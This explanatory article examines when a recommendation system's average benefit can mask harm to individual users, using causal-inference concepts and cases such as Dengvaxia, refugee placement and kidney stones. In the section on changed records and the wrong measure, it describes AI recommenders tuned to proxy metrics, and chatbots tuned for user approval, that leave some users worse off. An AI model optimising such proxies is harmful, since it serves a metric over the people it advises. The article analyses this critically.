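# When a benefit on average justifies harm to individuals in AI recommendations

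## What does it mean for a recommendation to be good on average and bad for someone?

A recommendation system uses what it has on record about a person to give advice, such as which drug to take, which training course to join, which product to buy, or what to do about a rash. Developers usually train and judge these AI systems on an average. They choose a measure, apply it to everyone who gets the advice, and keep the version with the highest mean. That version may still leave some people worse off than they would have been without it. People in medicine and moral philosophy have long asked when, if ever, the gains to others make this acceptable. Most of the vocabulary for stating the question precisely comes from the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

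Suppose a health assistant tells 1,000 people to take up hard daily exercise. 900 of them each gain 2 units of wellbeing. The other 100 have a heart condition that the exercise aggravates, and each loses 10 units. If we assume that one person's units can be compared with another's, which is a large assumption, the gains total 1,800 and the losses 1,000, so the average gain is 0.8 units per person. The advice is good on average, but one person in ten would have been better off ignoring it.

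A doctor with a favourite remedy could produce the same result, but only among that doctor's patients, while a single AI model applies one rule to everyone who uses it. At ten million users, the same proportions leave a million people worse off. Developers also tune these systems to very few numbers. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, mention survival time, recidivism and financial cost as typical targets, and point out that such a target depends only on which outcome occurred and not on why. Operators can often tell their users apart. On online platforms, according to Kallus (2022) in *What's the Harm?*, product managers routinely show a change to some users and not to others, compare the groups on a key metric such as retention, and can split the results by any user characteristic they have recorded.

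### The outcomes a person could have had

Each person has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), their wellbeing with the exercise advice, and Y(0), their wellbeing with no advice. The *individual treatment effect* is Y(1) − Y(0), which is +2 for each of the 900 and −10 for each of the 100.

Those figures can be known only in an invented example. *Causal Inference* (2024), the textbook by Hernán and Robins, begins with a patient called Zeus who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. To say that the transplant killed him, one has to know that he would have lived without it, and the book simply stipulates this. In practice, investigators can observe a person's outcome with the treatment or without it, but not both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

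The usual way round it is to give up on the individual. The developer gives the advice to a random half of the users, withholds it from the rest, and subtracts one mean from the other. The result is an estimate of the *average treatment effect*, or ATE:

ATE = E(Y(1) − Y(0)) = E(Y(1)) − E(Y(0))

where E stands for the mean over the whole population. The second equality does all the work. An average of differences equals a difference of averages, and the two averages on the right can come from different people. In the example the ATE is 0.8.

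An average effect can hide harm to individuals, as a table in *Causal Inference* shows for twenty members of Zeus's family. Ten of them would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Even a large, well-run trial on this family would show that transplants make no difference on average.

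A *recommendation policy* is a rule that maps what a system knows about a person to what it recommends to that person. If X stands for the recorded characteristics, a policy π assigns a 1 or a 0 to every value of X. The assistant's policy assigns 1 to everybody. A *welfare metric* is the measured quantity, averaged over people, that developers train the system to raise or use to judge it. Here it is mean wellbeing, E(Y(π(X))), the average outcome when each person gets whatever π assigns. In practice, the metric is more often a proxy such as clicks or renewals.

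### Averages among people who look alike

A natural remedy is to stop treating everybody the same. The *conditional average treatment effect*, or CATE, is the mean effect among people who share the same recorded characteristics:

CATE(x) = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x)

If the assistant has heart conditions on file, the CATE is −10 for people who have one and +2 for people who do not, and a sensible policy sends the advice only to the second group. Now suppose the file records only age, and that 200 of the 1,000 people are over sixty, including all 100 heart patients. The CATE for the over-sixties is then −4. A policy that exempts them raises the overall average from 0.8 to 1.6, but the 100 healthy older people each miss out on a benefit of 2 units. If the file instead records only whether someone is over forty, and 700 people are, the CATE for that group is about +0.3, so the advice goes to all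 of them and the 100 heart patients each lose 10 units.

Engineers sometimes call a CATE an "individual" effect, but Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, objects that it is not necessarily individual. Vegetabile simulates a population in which each person's effect is 1 + x + z, where the analyst can see x but not z. With a suitable correlation between the two, the CATE is exactly 1 at every value of x. Every subgroup the analyst could form would show the same average gain, yet the paper's numbers imply that about 36% of the people are made worse off. In another example, a randomised experiment with two recordable traits, sorting people by one trait produces groups that all gain on average, while sorting them by the other puts about 8% of them in groups that lose on average.

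A CATE is still an average, though over a smaller group, so large gains and large losses among people with identical records can cancel and leave a small effect. *Beyond Conditional Average Effects* (2026) therefore splits the CATE into a positive and a negative part. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that even when the CATE is clearly favourable, many people can be worse off if the difference between the two potential outcomes varies enough from person to person. The CATE is still the best guide a system has to any one user, because the system can treat people with identical records differently only by lottery.

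### Harm, compared with what?

This literature mostly uses a definition of harm from philosophy called the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. In symbols, the advice does *counterfactual harm* to a person when Y(1) < Y(0), and the size of the harm is Y(0) − Y(1). The *harm rate*, which Kallus calls the fraction negatively affected, is the share of people the advice harms. In the exercise example it is 10%.

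The ATE compares two means, whereas the harm rate, according to *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), concerns the fraction of the same individuals who end up worse off. Kallus illustrates the difference with a website test in which half the users click under the old design and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made every user who used to click stop and every user who didn't click start. The data are consistent with both, and in general even a perfect experiment only confines the harm rate to a range. Richens and colleagues prove that the average gain exactly equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The assistant's average gain of 0.8, for example, is 1.8 of benefit per person minus 1.0 of harm.

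These judgements all need something to compare the advice with. So far the *baseline* has been no advice, but the developer could also have chosen the exercise sheet that the local clinic already hands out, or the model that the assistant replaced. Suppose the clinic's programme is tougher, so it does healthy people more good and heart patients far more damage, and suppose the older model gave clumsier advice to everyone. If we set each person's wellbeing with no advice at zero, the comparisons are as follows.

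| Baseline | Each of the 900 under the baseline | Each of the 100 under the baseline | Average gain from the new advice | Share harmed by the new advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | 10% |
| Usual care (the clinic's sheet) | +3 | −20 | +0.1 | 90% |
| Last year's model | +1 | −12 | +1.1 | 0% |

In every row, the new advice leaves 900 users at +2 and 100 at −10. It is better on average than each alternative, but depending on the alternative, it harms a tenth of the users, nearly all of them, or none. Compared with usual care, the people with heart conditions are the ones who benefit. A company that tests each release only against the previous one would record no harm, although 100 of its users would have been better off never opening the app.

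Harm, like any causal effect, has to be measured against an alternative. Holland observes that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so an estimate of "the effect of aspirin" means nothing until somebody says what the patients would take instead. Richens and colleagues accordingly make the baseline an input to the calculation and decline to give a general rule for choosing it. In one of their cases, a doctor fails to give a patient the treatment that clinical guidelines require, and the patient dies. A passing stranger with no duty of care also does nothing, and the patient dies. The natural baseline is guideline care for the doctor and no treatment for the stranger, so the doctor's inaction has a positive expected harm and the stranger's has none. The results differ because the baselines reflect their different duties. Whoever sets the baseline for an AI system is therefore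 making a moral judgement about what its users were owed, even if it looks like a technical setting.

If each new option is compared only with the one before it, a series of changes that each help at least as many people as they harm can still leave most people worse off than they were under the first option. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show this with a hypothetical case involving three ways of managing latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with an extensively drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant strain. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics helps at least as many patients as it harms, and so does switching from strong antibiotics to weak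 ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months, and compares each model only with the previous one, could likewise leave most users worse off than they were with the first model.

The circle arises because counting winners and losers ignores how much each person gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only when its expected utility is lower than the standard of care's, which gives a consistent ranking once the utilities are fixed. Applied to the whole population, that definition implies that the exercise advice harms nobody, which is hard to accept given the 100 people it leaves worse off.

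### Who counts as identifiable?

People often object that a policy sacrifices identifiable individuals to improve a statistic. The word "identifiable" covers three situations, which differ in what a developer can do about the harm and in what the people harmed can complain about.

Sometimes recorded traits identify in advance the people a recommendation would harm. Suppose the heart condition is on file and the CATE for those who have it is −10. A policy that exempts them raises the average to 1.8 and harms nobody, so the average and the individual are not in conflict. If the harm happens anyway, it is probably because nobody checked, a rule forbids using the trait, separate advice costs money, or the trait identifies the group only roughly, as age did above. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, use the term "interventionist harm" only for giving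 a patient the option with the worse expected outcome given that patient's known and relevant features. They connect avoiding it with a doctor's duty of due care. A user whom the assistant could have individually warned has the same kind of complaint.

In other cases, the losers can be identified only afterwards. Suppose nobody has a diagnosis, but six weeks into the exercise programme 100 of the 1,000 people develop chest pains. When the assistant gave the advice, each person had, as far as anyone could tell, a nine in ten chance of gaining 2 and a one in ten chance of losing 10. The moral question is whether the assistant may take that gamble on their behalf. The practical work is to watch for the symptom, stop the advice, treat or compensate those it hurt, and record the warning signs so that others at risk can be identified in advance. Even here, blaming the exercise for one person's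 chest pains assumes that this person would have stayed well without it. Holland compares such assumptions to the belief that flicking a light switch shows what the switch does, which is reasonable if the light was steady before, but much less so if it had been flickering by itself.

Sometimes no one can ever identify the people a recommendation harms. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of those who go untreated, and a drug that cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. Of 1,000 patients who take it, 200 die. On the paper's figures, 100 of these would have recovered without the drug and 100 would have died anyway, and nothing in their medical records distinguishes the two groups. Sarvet and Stensrud stress that, except in extreme circumstances, patients never learn which of these types they were. They conclude that a policy-maker who relies on such types is relying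 on something no one can confirm or deny.

There may be no fact in advance about whom a recommendation will harm. *Russian roulette* (2024), by Gelman and Mikhaeil, treats potential outcomes as random. If the treatment includes spinning the cylinder, no characteristic of the player determines beforehand whether the chamber will be empty. On this view, a risky recommendation worsens each person's odds, and no particular people were always going to be hurt by it. In *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect on one person can also vary over time and with the method of measurement. For example, a programme that usually helps someone might harm them in the week after a bad flu. They also find that the effect on the same person can be positive under one definition and negative under another.

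When nobody can identify the people a recommendation harms, a developer cannot warn, exempt or compensate them, and can only decide what harm rate to accept. Philosophers call such people statistical persons, as opposed to identified ones, and disagree about whether the difference matters morally. On one reading of American malpractice doctrine that Sarvet and Stensrud discuss, a provider is liable only if it was possible to determine, at the time of treatment, that the bad outcome would not occur but for the provider's action. A high probability is not enough. By that test none of the 200 families has a claim, although 100 of the patients would be alive without the drug.

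## How does raising the average leave some people worse off?

If the exercise advice helped everyone by the same 0.8 units, the average would describe each person correctly and nobody would have grounds for complaint. But an option usually helps some people more than others and hurts a few, which statisticians call *heterogeneous treatment effects*. A developer who knows that effects vary can do better than making one recommendation for all. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) describes the standard rule, which is to recommend the option to exactly those groups whose conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is positive.

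It takes one line to see why the rule works. The average outcome under a policy π is

E(Y(π(X))) = E(Y(0)) + E(CATE(X) × π(X))

The first term is what people would have had with no advice, which the policy cannot change. The second adds up the CATEs of the groups that get the advice, weighted by their size. This sum is largest when the policy advises every group with a positive CATE and no group with a negative one, so no other policy using the same records can reach a higher average.

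The rule guarantees only a better average. It gives the advice to everyone in a group whose gains outweigh its losses, including the people who lose. The proof also assumes that people don't alter their records and that the developer knows the average effect on each group (the CATE), may treat groups differently, has enough of the option to go around, and measures what matters to the people advised. When one of these assumptions fails, more people can get hurt.

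### What a better record is worth

The harm often comes from a trait that nobody recorded. The average gain is 0.8 if the assistant cannot identify who has a heart condition and 1.8 if it can, so a perfect test for the condition is worth 1 unit per person. A developer who cares only about the average should accept up to that much expense or inconvenience per user to run the test.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a questionnaire catches 80 of the 100 heart patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. The advice now reaches 810 healthy people, who gain a total of 1,620 units, and 20 heart patients, who lose a total of 200. The average benefit is 1.42 units per person, which is 0.62 more than without the questionnaire but 0.38 less than with the perfect test. Of that 0.38 shortfall, 0.20 is harm to the heart patients the questionnaire missed and 0.18 is benefit the wrongly flagged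 people didn't get. The 90 wrongly flagged people also have a complaint, because each would have been 2 units better off if the developer hadn't introduced the questionnaire.

Now suppose the questionnaire makes each person 0.7 units worse off. Skipping it then gives the best average, but 80 people whom the developer could have warned lose 10 units each so that 1,000 people can avoid losing 0.7 units each.

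The value of a test also depends on what the developer already knows. In the version of the example where all the heart patients are over sixty, exempting everyone over sixty gave an average of 1.6, which beats the questionnaire. Adding the questionnaire to that exemption would not raise the average further. With the same error rates, the questionnaire would clear 90 healthy over-sixties and 20 heart patients, and the cleared group would gain 180 units and lose 200. The best policy would still exempt everyone over sixty, so the questionnaire would change nobody's advice. It would therefore be worth nothing, because by this accounting information has value only if it can change a recommendation.

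### Dengvaxia

Sanofi Pasteur's dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, is a well-documented case. Its three large trials enrolled 35,146 children aged 2 to 16, and on average the vaccine worked. According to *State of the Art on Vaccine Development Against Dengue Infection*, its efficacy against confirmed dengue in 9-to-16-year-olds ranged from 47% to 83% across the four types of the virus. Its efficacy against infection without symptoms was 33.5% overall, but 41.7% in children who had already had dengue and about zero in those who had not.

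Hospital follow-up then found extra admissions among the youngest vaccinated children. *The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries* puts the relative risk for vaccinated 2-to-5-year-olds at 7.45 and argues that the vaccine was making the disease worse in children with no previous infection. The trial data did not settle this at first. Laydon, Dorigatti and colleagues (2021) note in *Efficacy profile of the CYD-TDV dengue vaccine revealed by Bayesian survival analysis* that the effects of age and past infection were still unresolved. The two are hard to separate because young children have had less time to catch dengue.

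A later reanalysis by Sridhar and colleagues sorted the children by past infection. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* gives its five-year results for those aged 9 to 16. The table scales these results so that an unvaccinated child who has never had dengue has a risk of 1.

| Past dengue infection | Vaccinated | Risk of hospitalisation | Risk of severe dengue |
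|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No | Yes | 1.44 | 2.32 |
| Yes | No | 1.72 | 2.76 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The third row helps to explain the second. A second dengue infection tends to be worse than a first. *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), the report of the US advisory committee on immunisation, suggests that in a child who has never been infected, the vaccine acts as a silent first infection, so the child's first real infection behaves more like a second.

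The Philippines vaccinated 830,000 children. If 15% of them had never had dengue, the vaccine put about 125,000 at higher risk. Vaccination lowers the risk of hospitalisation by 1.38 percentage points for children with a past infection and raises it by 0.44 points for the others. For every 10,000 children vaccinated, it therefore prevents about 117 hospitalisations and causes about 6.6, a ratio of about 18 to 1. For severe dengue the ratio is about 10 to 1. By the same arithmetic, the vaccine would prevent more hospitalisations than it caused even if it raised the risk for most of the children, as long as fewer than about three quarters had never had dengue.

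The World Health Organization nevertheless moved to screening before vaccination. From September 2018, according to *Efficacy of Dengue Vaccines in the Prevention of Severe Dengue in Children*, it recommended the vaccine only for people aged 9 to 45 with evidence of a past infection. The number of hospitalisations alone would not clearly justify this change. If vaccination without screening prevents 18 hospitalisations for each one it causes, then screening causes more hospitalisations than it prevents when the blood test misses more than about one in eighteen previously infected children, who are then denied the vaccine. This is true even if the test never wrongly clears a never-infected child for vaccination. Where dengue is as common as in the Philippines, screening with a less sensitive test means accepting more illness overall to avoid causing it in people who have never been infected.

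### One rule for everyone, or too few places

Good records can't protect the people a policy harms if everyone must get the same advice. This may be required because a company publishes a single guideline or because a law forbids it to use a trait. If the assistant has every heart condition on file but must give all 1,000 people the same advice, it can choose only between an average gain of 0.8 and no gain. It chooses 0.8, so the 100 people the developer knows will be harmed are still worse off.

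Scarcity has a similar effect, because giving an option to one person takes it from another. Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, imagine two towns with 50 places each. The 50 refugees in group A have a 90% chance of finding work in the first town and 70% in the second. For the 50 in group B, the chances are 20% and 10%. Everyone would do better in the first town, but group A gains more from it, so giving group A all 50 places there produces the most expected jobs, 50 in total against 47.5 under a lottery. Group B's expected jobs fall from 7.5 under the lottery to 5, even though the predictions are accurate and no records are missing.

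Governments already place refugees this way, and Switzerland has tested the method in a randomized trial. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 cases (individuals or families) that the Swiss migration authority placed between 2020 and 2023. The usual procedure spreads refugees across the 26 cantons by quota, without predicting where they would find work. In the trial, a random draw decided whether the placement officer saw a canton chosen by an algorithm called GeoMatch or one drawn at random from the open places. Neither officers nor refugees knew how the recommended canton had been chosen, and officers followed about 97% of the recommendations. The two groups had separate but identical quotas, so the algorithm could not get better results merely by sending more people to cantons with more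 jobs.

Refugees in the control group, who were placed in the ordinary way, worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. Placement by the algorithm raised that share by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33. The gain was 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic had stopped distorting the labour market. In month 36, at least one person was working in 47.7% of the control group's cases, and the algorithm raised that share by 5.2 points.

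In the later cohorts, the whole distribution of outcomes looked better or no worse under the algorithm. The share of cases with no work over three years was 34.4% with the algorithm and 39.0% without it. The paper argues that a refugee who did not know their own circumstances would have reason to prefer the algorithm. It also states that these comparisons do not show individual gains and losses. The 4.6-point drop could mean that about five cases in a hundred found work and none lost it, or that fifteen found work and ten lost it.

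Some people are likely to end up worse off. The Swiss register does not record education, occupation, work history or knowledge of the local language, so a nurse and a farm labourer who match on age, sex, nationality and the few other recorded traits get the same prediction. The algorithm also maximises total employment, so it will sometimes give a person's best canton to somebody else. Freund and colleagues compared a similar method with random placement, using data on 2016 arrivals in the United States and the Netherlands. Most groups did at least as well as they could have expected from random placement. The exceptions were some small groups in the American data, where the smallest country of origin had a single refugee.

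### When the estimates are wrong

The Swiss gain was also only roughly half the forecast. An earlier test on historical data had predicted that better placement would raise employment by 11 percentage points in the third year. Tighter quotas explain some of the gap, but forecasts of this kind can also overstate gains. An algorithm that picks the place with the highest predicted success for each person will tend to pick places where the prediction is too high. If the developer uses the same kind of predictions to measure the result, those errors count as gains.

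Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, 2026) simulated a refugee programme in which no placement rule could beat chance, yet the usual evaluation method still reported gains of around 60%. They also found that 53 of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in a leading management journal had relied on that method. In reply, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, 2026) re-examined the original American results, giving weight to refugees who happened to have gone where the algorithm would have sent them. The estimated gains held up, at 10 to 21 percentage points, though some of the confidence intervals include zero. Together with the trial, this makes it hard to believe that matching has no benefit, but predictions of how large the gain will be deserve much less trust.

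Bad predictions can leave whole groups of people worse off. In *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of 100 refugees and gave a placement algorithm predictions that were 60% too high in half the locations and 60% too low in the rest. The algorithm did worse than a random shuffle in about 16% of the groups, and in 41% it did worse than a placement officer who got half the placements right and shuffled the others. Even with perfectly accurate probabilities, it did worse than the random shuffle in 6% of the groups, purely by chance.

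Splitting people into smaller groups to correct a misleading average can also mislead, because small groups give noisy estimates. A classic example is ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin for suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 given a placebo. Peto (2011) recounts in *Current misconception 3* that when the investigators divided the patients by star sign, aspirin seemed useless for those born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo, but seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

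This was not a freak result. At the trial's overall death rates, each of twelve equal groups has roughly a 7% chance of showing no benefit by luck, so it is more likely than not that at least one will. Someone who searches thousands of combinations of traits, as machine-learning methods do, will find many such groups. (Pooled and split figures can also point in opposite directions for reasons that have nothing to do with luck.)

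Acting on a subgroup difference that isn't real harms the people in that subgroup. If the exercise assistant withholds its advice from 150 healthy people because of a fluke in the data, each of them misses 2 units of benefit and the average falls by 0.3. In medicine, one such mistake lasted for years. A 1978 trial of aspirin in people who had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief "mini-stroke", seemed to show no benefit for women, who made up only 179 of its 585 patients. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the US regulator approved aspirin after such attacks for men only, and did not include women until 1998.

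Newer methods have not solved this. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 40,000 patients between them. Each method was trained on one set of patients to predict who would gain more or less from aspirin, then tested on other patients. One measure was the chance that a method correctly ranks two matched pairs of patients by how much treatment helped, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the smaller trial, the International Stroke Trial, one method based on random forests, which average many decision trees, scored 0.97 on the patients it was trained on and 0.49 on new ones. All 17 methods scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on new patients in that trial.

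Aspirin may affect most stroke patients in much the same way, in which case there was little difference to find. In simulations where patients did differ, some of the simpler methods recovered the differences when the model had the right form. But a developer cannot know beforehand which situation applies, and the methods reported large differences between patients either way. Chen and colleagues warn that withholding a treatment from patients whom a model wrongly expects it to harm can be worse than treating everyone. Reporting a margin of error helps only partly. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that prediction intervals for individual effects are guaranteed only on average, so a 90% interval can be right for 90% of users overall but wrong for most members of a small group.

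The extra risk to never-infected children from Dengvaxia was not statistically significant either. *Dengue Vaccine* gives a relative risk of hospitalisation of 1.41, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 2.68, and attributes the uncertainty to small numbers. Unlike the star-sign finding, though, the Dengvaxia finding had a known mechanism, researchers had warned of the harm before the reanalysis, and the harm appeared in the group where the mechanism predicted it.

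Peto similarly recommends naming one subgroup before the trial begins and saying which way the difference should go. Otherwise, he suggests, doctors should usually assume that a treatment cuts risk by about the same proportion in everyone, and ask how much risk each patient faces without it. A drug that cuts deaths by a quarter saves five lives per hundred patients if twenty would have died, but only one per four hundred if one in a hundred would have died. If the drug has serious side effects, the small benefit to low-risk patients may be reason enough not to give it to them, and doctors can identify these patients without searching for subgroups.

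### Changed records and the wrong measure

So far, the people in these examples have not changed their records. Suppose instead that a gym offers a discount to anyone the assistant advises to exercise, and 40 of the 100 heart patients delete their diagnosis to get it. Those 40 lose 10 units each, which lowers the average from 1.8 to 1.4.

Bong studies the same problem in a programme that helps people build credit. Applicants can improve their records by getting a friend to add them to an established credit card, which makes them eligible without making the programme any better for them. In Bong's simulation, the standard CATE rule achieved 0.163 units of benefit per person out of a possible 0.298. The whole shortfall came from people who got into the programme and were left worse off by it.

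Raising the bar high enough to keep out almost everyone the programme would harm recovered most of the lost benefit, bringing it to 0.283. But the higher bar also shut out people who would have gained and could not easily alter their records, perhaps because they had no friend with a good card. Setting a separate bar for each group, based on how easily its members could change their records, brought the benefit to 0.297. Institutions may not be allowed to set separate bars. If so, they have to choose between harming some of the people who can game the rule and excluding some of those who cannot.

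Better data cannot fix the last source of harm, which is a measure of success that leaves the harm out. Suppose the exercise company judges its assistant by minutes of exercise per week. Everyone who takes the advice exercises more, so the CATE on that measure is positive for all 1,000 people. The assistant will recommend hard exercise to the heart patients even if it has their diagnoses, and auditors who use the same measure will find no one worse off. The same risk arises when developers tune chatbots for users' approval.

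The Swiss authority asked for a more sensible target, the share of months in work over three years, but that can also differ from what is good for a particular refugee. The register contains no wages, so a month of washing dishes counts the same as a month of engineering. An engineer who spends two years learning German and requalifying scores poorly because those months count as months out of work. The officials also wanted the tool to average the predictions for the adults in a family. A canton where a husband is likely to work much more and his wife somewhat less can therefore score higher than one where both would have found jobs.

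## What if the overall figures and the subgroup figures disagree?

The exercise advice helped people on average and hurt one group. Records can also show one option with better results overall and the other with better results in every group. Statisticians call this seemingly impossible pattern *Simpson's paradox*, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects around 1900. A developer who finds it has to decide which figures to act on, and the wrong choice can make the advice worse for every group.

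### The kidney stones

The standard example is a study of kidney stone treatments at a group of London hospitals. In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) looked at 350 patients who had open surgery (treatment A) and 350 who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation (treatment B). They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. B succeeded more often and cost about half as much.

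Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, reprint the results divided by the size of the stones.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

A did better with small stones and with large ones, yet B did better overall. Each overall rate is a weighted average of the two rates above it, and the weights are the shares of that treatment's patients who had small and large stones:

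A: 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%

B: 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% = 83%

Three quarters of A's patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of B's. As Bottou explains in *Confounding*, doctors tried to avoid open surgery unless the stones were very large, so A got the harder cases. Across both treatments, 88% of small-stone patients were treated successfully, but only 72% of large-stone patients were. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* compares this 16-point gap with the 5-point gap between the treatments. Stone size affected success much more than the choice of treatment did, so B could look better overall just because it got the easier cases.

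If a developer trains a recommender on these 700 records but leaves out stone size, the system will predict an 83% success rate for B and recommend it to everybody. Statisticians call this problem *confounding*, because a third variable, here stone size, influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) notes that machine-learning methods usually capture associations rather than causal effects, so more records of the same kind would not help.

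To estimate what each policy would achieve, we can apply each treatment's two success rates to the whole mix of patients, of whom 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones:

Everyone gets A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%

Everyone gets B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

Compared with giving everyone A, following the system's advice would lower the success rate by about 6 percentage points for small stones and 4 for large ones, which is about 38 fewer successes among 700 patients. The developer would expect 83% of treatments to succeed, but only 78% would. That is also lower than the doctors' success rate of 80.3% (562 patients) with a mixture of treatments.

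A patient might reasonably accept slightly lower odds of success at three months to avoid major surgery. Shockwave lithotripsy, which breaks up stones from outside the body, was a better option than either of the other two treatments. It succeeded in 92% of 328 patients, caused no blood loss and was the cheapest of the three. It also had the highest success rate for both sizes of stone, so a recommender that could choose it would have given the right advice even from the pooled records.

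The famous comparison between A and B illustrates the arithmetic well, but it is also weak evidence for open surgery. Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention*, list the different open operations separately. Subtracting their counts from the usual table shows that 43 of A's 87 small-stone patients had a ureterolithotomy, an operation on the tube below the kidney, and that all 43 operations succeeded. Loukas and Chung leave this operation out because of gaps in the original data on stone size. Without it, A succeeds in 38 of 44 small-stone cases, or 86%, which is no better than B. Even in the usual table, none of the three differences between A and B is statistically significant at the 5% level.

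### When to split the figures

The more detailed table is not always the right one. Pearl (2013) shows why in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, using an invented table of 80 patients, half of whom took a drug.

| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 30 recovered (60%) | 7 of 10 recovered (70%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 recovered (20%) | 9 of 30 recovered (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 recovered (50%) | 16 of 40 recovered (40%) |

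Suppose first that group 1 is men and group 2 is women. Men recover more often with or without the drug, and they were also more likely to take it, so the overall figures make the drug look better than it is. Half of the 80 patients are men, so 40% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug and 50% would if nobody did. The subgroup figures are the right ones to use here because they correctly show that the drug does harm.

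Now suppose that a coin toss decided who took the drug, and that the groups are patients whose blood pressure was low (group 1) or high (group 2) a month later. The counts are the same, but this time the drug changed the size of the groups. Of the 40 untreated patients, 10 ended up with low pressure, compared with 30 of the 40 who took the drug. On the simplest reading, the drug moves half of all patients from high pressure to low. Since untreated patients with low pressure recover 40 points more often than those with high pressure, this adds 20 points to the recovery rate. The drug also has a side effect that lowers the recovery rate by 10 points at either level of pressure. The net gain is 10 points, which equals the pooled difference. Someone who compared only patients with the same final blood pressure would count the side effect but miss the benefit of lowering blood pressure.

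The same 80 records therefore justify opposite recommendations, and no statistical test can distinguish the two situations, so the developer needs to know what caused what. If a variable influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared, as stone size did, the developer should split the figures by it. If the treatment influenced the variable, as with blood pressure here, and the aim is to know the treatment's whole effect, the developer should keep the figures combined.

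When splitting is right, the average effect comes from the calculation used for the kidney stones. In general form it is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where Y is success, Z is the third variable, the sum runs over all its values, and do(X) means that everyone gets treatment X. The pooled success rate is P(Y | X), the rate among those who happened to get X, which is a different quantity if Z influenced who they were.

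Splitting the figures by a variable can create bias even if the variable was recorded before the treatment. Suppose that anxious people are more likely to see a specialist and to ask for a certain drug, and that seriously ill people are also more likely to see a specialist. Among patients who saw one, the calm people are then more likely than the anxious people to be seriously ill. They are also less likely to take the drug, so the drug will look better than it is. If anxiety doesn't affect recovery and illness doesn't affect who asks for the drug, the pooled figures don't have this bias, which comes from splitting them by specialist visits. Pearl's general rule, the *back-door criterion*, is to choose variables that remove every misleading link between treatment and outcome, leaving out any variable that the treatment affects.

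The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real case in which the subgroup figures mislead. Between 1992 and 2002, average verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, fell in every group of students sorted by school grades. The average for A+ students, for example, fell from 619 to 607. Yet the overall average rose from 501 to 516. Schools had been giving higher grades, which moved the best students in each group into the group above, so the falling scores do not show that students were getting worse.

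This is a problem for AI systems that interpret data for users. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of language models' causal reasoning, includes a drug that looks beneficial overall but harms patients in every age group. A model gets full marks if it identifies age as the confounder, reads the subgroup figures correctly and calls the overall figure misleading. That answer is right for age, but a model that had only learned to distrust overall figures could also give it, and would get the blood-pressure case wrong.

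### Reversals in recommender records

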